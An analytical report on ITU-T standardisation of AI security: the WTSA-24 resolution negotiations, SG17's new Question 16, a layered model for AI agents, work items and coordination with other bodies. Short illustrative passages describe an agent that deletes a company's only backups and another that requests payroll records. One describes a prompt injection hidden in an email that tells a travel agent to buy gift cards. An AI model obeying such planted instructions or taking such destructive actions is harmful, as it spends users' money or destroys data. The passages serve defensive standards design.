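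The Asia-Pacific countries submitted their draft resolution, with "safety and trustworthiness" in its title, on 22 September. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft New Resolution [APT-AI]* (2024) defined AI safety as operation without "intolerable or unacceptable risks" in telecommunication environments, and trustworthiness as users' ability to rely confidently on a system. It would have required the study groups to develop Recommendations on both, including definitions, assessment procedures and tools. The groups would also have promoted studies on AI risk assessment, "strategies against adversarial attacks" and the reduction of bias.

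The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (2024) recorded endorsements of this draft from 20 of the 38 administrations in its table. Australia, Japan and Korea were not among them, although the draft's lead contact, Hongki Cha, was Korean. A missing endorsement doesn't necessarily mean opposition, and Japan endorsed only a minority of the region's proposals.

Australia's position is clearer because it joined a rival draft one day later. Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) has almost the same title as Resolution 101. The three countries wanted the study groups to continue their AI work "within their mandates and core competencies", and noted that a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC was already writing AI standards. They proposed no task on safety or trustworthiness.

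An ad hoc group set up to negotiate a common text had a draft by 19 October. ITU's *Draft New Resolution [AI]* (2024) already had the three countries' title. The programme committee forwarded the text two days later, and the plenary had agreed to it by 23 October. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *List of APT Common Proposal (ACPs) and Status* (2024) lists the proposal under its original title, about safety and trustworthiness, as "Agreed by Plenary".

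Australia, Canada and the United States got most of what they wanted. Both instructions to the study groups follow their draft closely, although the words "core competencies" and the name of the ISO/IEC committee are gone. The Asia-Pacific countries got guidelines, best practices and assessment procedures, as well as the two mentions of trustworthiness in the preamble. The final text also keeps the word "tools" from their draft, but the tools are now for efficiency and capability instead of safety and trustworthiness. The former Soviet states got a paragraph about cooperation with ISO and IEC, and an invitation to use an existing Council working group instead of a new one on AI.

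One small edit bears directly on SG17. The three countries had written "security for AI-enabled networks and protocols", a fairly clear reference to protecting AI. The final list has "security" and "AI-enabled networks and protocols" as separate items. This made the text more general, but it also removed the closest thing to an instruction on the security of AI still left in the negotiated text.

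### The arguments over a wider role

The Asia-Pacific countries reasoned that a malfunctioning or misused AI system could damage the networks everybody depends on. Technology crosses borders, so they wanted global standards for testing it. They said ITU had more than 220 AI standards published or in development but needed to focus on safety. They also said developing countries were struggling to keep pace with AI.

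The three countries gave their reasons in one sentence, saying that a resolution should complement Resolution 214 with a focus on ITU-T's own activities. DNSRF's *WTSA-24*, a blog post by an internet research group that wanted to keep ITU's role narrow, argues more fully against a wider role. DNSRF was pleased that negotiators had kept out both the safety tasks and the new Council working group. It feared that ITU would duplicate standards work under way elsewhere. It also saw a long-running attempt by "non-democratic governments" to move internet standards into ITU, where states have more power, and away from bodies in which companies and engineers take part directly.

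The worry about duplication was reasonable, since ISO and IEC were already doing similar work and a model's resistance to tampering depends little on whether a phone company uses it. But the Asia-Pacific draft was narrower than this criticism suggests, because its sponsors limited nearly every clause to telecommunications. The three countries did the same in their draft, so the disagreement was mainly about safety and trustworthiness. Defences against adversarial attacks were ordinary security work, but bias and discrimination were fairly far from network engineering.

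SG17 lost little when the clause on adversarial attacks disappeared, because the clause was addressed to every study group and would have strengthened the others' claims to AI security as much as SG17's. On 22 October, a day after forwarding the AI resolution, the same committee forwarded Resolution 2, which gives SG17 the task of securing AI systems.

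## How AI security got its own Question in 2026

When the study period began in 2025, none of SG17's twelve Questions dealt specifically with AI. Most AI drafts went to Question 7, on secure application services, which had grown out of standards for password login, peer-to-peer services and trusted third parties. SG17 started 14 work items there in April 2025, and ten of them concerned AI, judging by their titles in ITU's list. One covered security requirements for AI agents, and another covered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a narrower job. Only one of the 26 new items under other Questions had AI in its title. Taddei counts 22 AI items from that meeting, twice the 11 identifiable from titles, so he may be including drafts that touch on AI without naming it.

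In December all eleven new items under Question 7 concerned AI, counting "intelligent customer services" as AI. ITU lists seven more under Questions 3, 4, 8 and 10, on subjects such as AI cloud platforms and security incidents in generative AI services. Question 7 was becoming an AI Question in all but name, while experts elsewhere in SG17 were also starting AI drafts.

### From a workshop to a Question

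SG17 began preparing before the New Delhi assembly. According to ITU, its workshop on generative AI on 19 February 2024 drew more than 270 people, and SG17 set up a correspondence group on AI security at the meeting that followed. In September 2024 SG17 extended the group's work. Experts under Question 1 also planned a series of online sessions, with an AI mapping and roadmap as their first priority, according to ITU. Taddei's slides show 16 such sessions between October and March, most of them about AI.

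In April 2025, SG17 re-established its correspondence group on AI security strategy and started a technical report on the same subject, XSTR.AIsec. By August, according to Taddei, this group and the correspondence group on restructuring were building consensus for a new Question. At its December meeting, SG17 listed the strategy report as agreed, closed the AI group and proposed Question 16, "Artificial intelligence (AI) security".

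The text then went through the same steps as the merger of Questions 3 and 10. TSAG adopted it in January 2026, a consultation of member states began on 3 February, and ITU announced its approval on 27 April. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a formal letter from SG17 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), instead dates the Question to a virtual plenary on 9 April. Probably the consultation had closed by then and the 27 April circular only reported the result.

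SG17 and TSAG decided that AI security needed its own Question, and they used the ordinary procedure for changing Questions between assemblies. The assembly had given SG17 three AI tasks but played no part in these steps.

### Four dimensions of AI security

SG17 copied the assembly's three tasks into Question 16 almost word for word. It then set out four "complementary dimensions", three of which roughly match those tasks: *security of AI*, *security through AI* (using it for defence) and *security against AI misuse and abuse*. The fourth, *security in AI-enabled applications*, concerns the risks of adopting AI in sectors such as health care, finance, transport and manufacturing.

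SG17 added the dimension on applications itself, and this dimension takes the group furthest from telecommunications. The assembly's condition for work on securing AI was that it be "in support of telecommunications/ICTs", which a hospital's diagnostic model doesn't obviously meet. SG17 got around this by referring to "ICT-enabled sectors", a term that covers nearly every hospital and bank.

SG17 also took up some of what negotiators had kept out of the instructions in Resolution 101. It put trustworthiness into several of Question 16's 13 tasks, along with adversarial testing and a classification of AI risks, but left out bias. It also avoided the word "safety", writing instead that "safeguards" are "a derived attribute", to be achieved through security, dependability and risk management. "Safety" would read more naturally there, so perhaps somebody changed the word to avoid repeating the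 argument from New Delhi.

The work is supposed to cover an AI system's whole life, from design, training and evaluation to deployment, operation and retirement, with suitable controls at each stage. For a phone company's fraud detector, this could mean checking where the training data came from, logging who queries the running model, and deleting stored customer records when the company retires it. SG17 also has to define the responsibilities of developers, operators, service providers and users. These definitions could be the most useful part for a company that buys a model, since the buyer usually can't inspect the training data and has to know what to ask of the seller.

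Only one of Question 16's 13 tasks, developing threat models, has exclusions. SG17 is to leave out risks specific to big data, cloud computing, identity management, communication networks and distributed ledgers. Questions 2, 8, 10 and 14 cover those subjects. SG17 already applies this boundary loosely. In June 2026 it put security guidelines for mobile networks driven by AI agents under Question 2, but a trust framework for "Agentic-AI-enabled Telecommunication Networks" under Question 16.

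### A layered model for AI agents

The most ambitious part of Question 16 concerns agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals with little human intervention. SG17 wants a model of these systems resembling Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the seven-layer description of networks from the 1980s. OSI separates, for example, the signal on a cable from the route a message takes, so engineers can change one without redesigning the other. Taddei's slides link the idea to SG17's AI security workshop of July 2025. He wrote that the metaphor works only "to a certain degree". Agents also need a trust model, which networks didn't need 40 years ago.

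SG17 proposes four layers: perception, planning, decision and action. A separate "security and trust control plane" would authorize an agent's actions and enforce policies while the agent runs. For example, an agent might read a customer's email, plan a trip, choose a flight and pay for it. An attacker could hide an instruction to buy gift cards in an email. The instruction would enter at the perception layer, but the agent would spend money only at the action layer. The control plane could compare the payment with what the customer had authorized and block it, even if the attacker had fooled the agent at every earlier step.

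The comparison with OSI may not hold for the layers. In many agents a single language model interprets the input, makes the plan and chooses the action, so there may be no boundary between those steps where a standard could require a check. The boundary between the model and the tools it uses is much clearer, so the control plane could be useful even if the four layers provide little more than terminology.

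### How Questions 7, 10 and 16 share the agents

Under the revised Question 7, SG17 studies agents in applications such as web services, e-commerce and digital finance, and how to protect the data they handle. Question 10 covers an agent's identity, including a unique identifier, a record of who created it and a link to the person or company it acts for. SG17 calls one part of this "Know Your Agent", after banks' know-your-customer checks. Question 16 covers the architecture, the control plane and the security of the protocols that connect agents with tools and each other.

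For the travel agent, a standard under Question 10 might explain how an airline checks that the agent really acts for the customer. A standard under Question 7 might cover the booking service, and one under Question 16 might cover the agent's defences against the hidden instruction. This division is reasonable, but SG17 didn't keep to it fully. Question 10 also mentions agent communication protocols, including MCP and A2A, and contains general aims for the security, trustworthiness and certification of AI.

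In its letter to the IETF, SG17 listed 25 work items on agentic AI, 17 of them new in June 2026. Question 16 has 15 of the 25, Question 10 has six, Question 7 has two, and Questions 1 and 2 have one each.

### Sorting real work items

The four dimensions fit some of SG17's work better than the rest. The table sorts six work items by their titles and, for those on agentic AI, by the summaries ITU sent to the IETF.

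| Work item | Subject | Question | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.2211 | Security requirements for AI systems | 16 | Security of AI |
| X.1753 | Data security using machine learning in big data infrastructure | 8 | Security through AI |
| XSTR.OCC-LLM | Offensive cyber capabilities of large language models | 16 | Security against misuse |
| X.srm-AIphs | AI agents in public health services | 7 | Security in applications |
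| X.sem-ddm | Security evaluation of deepfake detectors | 16 | Fits three |
| XSTR.magAI-behavior | Controls on the behaviour of agents with several goals | 16 | Fits none well |

X.2211 is easy to classify. X.1753 probably belongs under security through AI, although its title could also mean protecting data while using machine learning. The report on offensive capabilities fits misuse, but defenders could also use its findings to decide which models to trust to find flaws in their own systems. The public health item clearly fits the applications dimension but still sits under Question 7, which has always been about applications.

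The deepfake item is hard to assign to a single dimension because a detector is a defensive use of AI, a deepfake is usually a misuse of it, and a security evaluation would presumably test whether a forger can fool the detector. The overlap matters little, since SG17 never said the dimensions were mutually exclusive.

The planned report XSTR.magAI-behavior addresses a gap in Question 16. SG17 mentioned "unintended behaviour" in the Question's introduction but didn't give it a dimension. For example, an agent that has to free up disk space might delete a company's only backups. If nobody attacked the agent or meant any harm, this is neither an attack on AI nor a misuse of it. The report deals with "emergent, misaligned and multi-objective behaviours" and draws on system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for their models. It starts from the premise that an agent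 weighing several goals has the same mathematical problem as a group combining its members' preferences.

### Three determined texts and a long queue

According to ITU, SG17 had determined three drafts under Question 16 by the end of its June 2026 meeting. They were X.2211; X.2212, on federated machine learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their raw data; and X.2214, on using AI to check whether an app's use of data matches its privacy policy. SG17 had also determined X.2213, guidelines for generative AI services, under Question 7, and agreed a technical report on security benchmarks for foundation models.

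None of the three Question 16 drafts had final approval when the meeting closed. Approval is more likely at the next full plenary, from 20 to 29 January 2027, than at the virtual plenaries planned for 7 October and 9 December 2026. SG17 has used virtual plenaries for approvals before, but ITU scheduled these two for announcements and liaison statements. Approval isn't guaranteed, since SG17 determined X.2210, on digital watermarking, in December 2025 and then failed to approve it the following June. SG17 did approve X.1753 in December 2025, but that Recommendation came from Question 8.

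Question 16 received 18 of the 71 new work items in June. They include guidelines for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering; a framework for robots and other "physical AI"; and a report on the weaknesses of OpenClaw, an AI agent framework. Another 14 items with AI or machine learning in their titles went to Questions 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10. AI items thus made up nearly half of the new work, and Question 16 received only a little more than half of them. Again, all four of Question 7's new items were about AI. South Korea's science ministry said that 14 of the new projects were Korean, across AI, 6G security and digital identity, according to Telecompaper's *Korea advances AI and 6G security standards at ITU-T meeting*.

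Some of the drafts are very similar. SG17 has been working on security requirements for AI agents since April 2025, and in June it added a "security framework and technical requirements" for *autonomous* AI agents. Other drafts cover agents' data, how agents call other agents or tools, and the software that orchestrates them. Unless SG17 merges some of these drafts, a company could need five documents to secure one agent. SG17 planned a "content week" in Chongqing, China, from 7 to 11 September to work on the drafts due for completion in January. The week was also to include a half-day workshop on AI security.

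The new Question may also slow the approval of AI security standards. In ITU's June list, Question 16 defaults to the traditional approval process (TAP), while Question 7 defaults to the alternative approval process (AAP). TAP is slower but gives governments more say. Of the 18 new items under Question 16, 12 are draft Recommendations that will go through TAP, and the other six are technical reports.

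### What the drafts would ask of an implementer

Question 16 sets tasks for SG17's experts, so it requires nothing of companies. The draft Recommendations would be voluntary even after approval. ITU restricts its working documents to members, so outsiders have to judge most drafts by their titles and published summaries.

One draft concerns APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses an AI service. Under the scope in ITU's letter, a provider would have to control who can call the service and which capabilities they can combine, keep customers' contexts separate, and keep logs. Another draft, on calls between agents, would add a standard workflow for calling another agent or an external tool.

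An "AI accountability manifest" would be a cryptographically verifiable declaration of an agent's identity, its operator's intentions and the limits of what it may do. A bank could refuse a payment from an agent whose manifest covered only travel research. SG17 promises "normative" mechanisms for this, yet plans to publish them in a technical report, which ITU classes as non-normative. A planned report on cryptographic methods for expressing how far one agent trusts another has the same contradiction. A report can still lead to a Recommendation. In December 2025 SG17 agreed a report on evaluating the security of AI in ICT, and six months later it started a draft Recommendation on the same subject.

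### The focus group on trust and identity

In June 2026, SG17 also approved a temporary group, open to non-members, to work on part of the subject: the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA). ITU (2026) announced the group on 9 July at the AI for Good summit. It does preparatory work and reports to SG17, but can't write Recommendations.

According to ITU's terms of reference, people need to know both what an agent is and "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act". The group therefore treats trust as something to evaluate continuously. If an agent that normally orders office supplies suddenly requests payroll records, that behaviour is a reason to stop it, even if its credentials are still valid. Possible outputs include a way of representing such warning signs as data, an analysis of agents that make payments, and a study of whether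 X.509 certificates can be adapted for agents.

Agent protocols, AI governance and the content of digital identities are outside the focus group's scope. Leaving out protocols makes sense, because Taddei's slides describe MCP and A2A as emerging de facto protocols but list trust management for agents as a gap. The boundary with Question 16 is less clear, because the focus group and Question 16 both include a trust control plane in their plans. Under the terms of reference, the chairs of SG17 and the focus group settle overlaps case by case.

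SG17 named Debora Comparin of Thales the group's chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei its vice-chair. The group planned to meet first in Paris in November 2026 and again in Geneva on 19 January 2027, the day before SG17's plenary opens.

The Next Web (2026) called a focus group "a slow instrument" and expected companies to set de facto standards while the group worked. Companies have already done so for protocols. Trust between organisations may be different, because no single AI company can decide whether a bank in one country should accept an agent registered in another. An international body may therefore have more room to set standards for trust, provided the banks and AI companies take part.

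### The risk of overlap with ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC

Other standards bodies were working on AI security before Question 16 existed. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has a committee called Securing Artificial Intelligence. ISO and IEC have joint subcommittees on AI and on information security, and a joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. A rule such as "protect training data against tampering" means much the same in all of these bodies' work, but if the details differ, a company may have to pay for several audits of the same model.

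ITU's text for Question 16 lists all these organisations as bodies to work with, and one of the Question's tasks is to harmonize terminology with them. The main tool is the liaison statement, a letter that the recipient is free to ignore. SG17's letter of 26 June 2026 shows the limits of this method. In it, SG17 asked the IETF's leadership to identify overlaps by 31 August, ideally in a table that the IETF would draw up, but SG17 had accepted its 17 new items on agents earlier that month. SG17 also wrote about its programme to the mobile industry association GSMA and, in ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), to the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login.

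Standards bodies coordinate better by sharing one text than by exchanging letters about two separate ones. SG17 regularly shares texts in other fields. Its cloud security standard X.1631 has an ISO/IEC equivalent, and SG17 adopted the OpenID Foundation's main login specification as Recommendation X.1285 instead of writing a competing one. However, ITU lists no equivalent from another body for X.2211, X.2212 or X.2214.

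The risk of duplication is greatest for general texts such as X.2211 and smaller for drafts such as the one on AI in telecommunication operations, where SG17's members know things that a general AI committee may not. Coordination with CEN and CENELEC will probably be the hardest, because so few Europeans attend SG17 that it can't rely on experts who take part in both.
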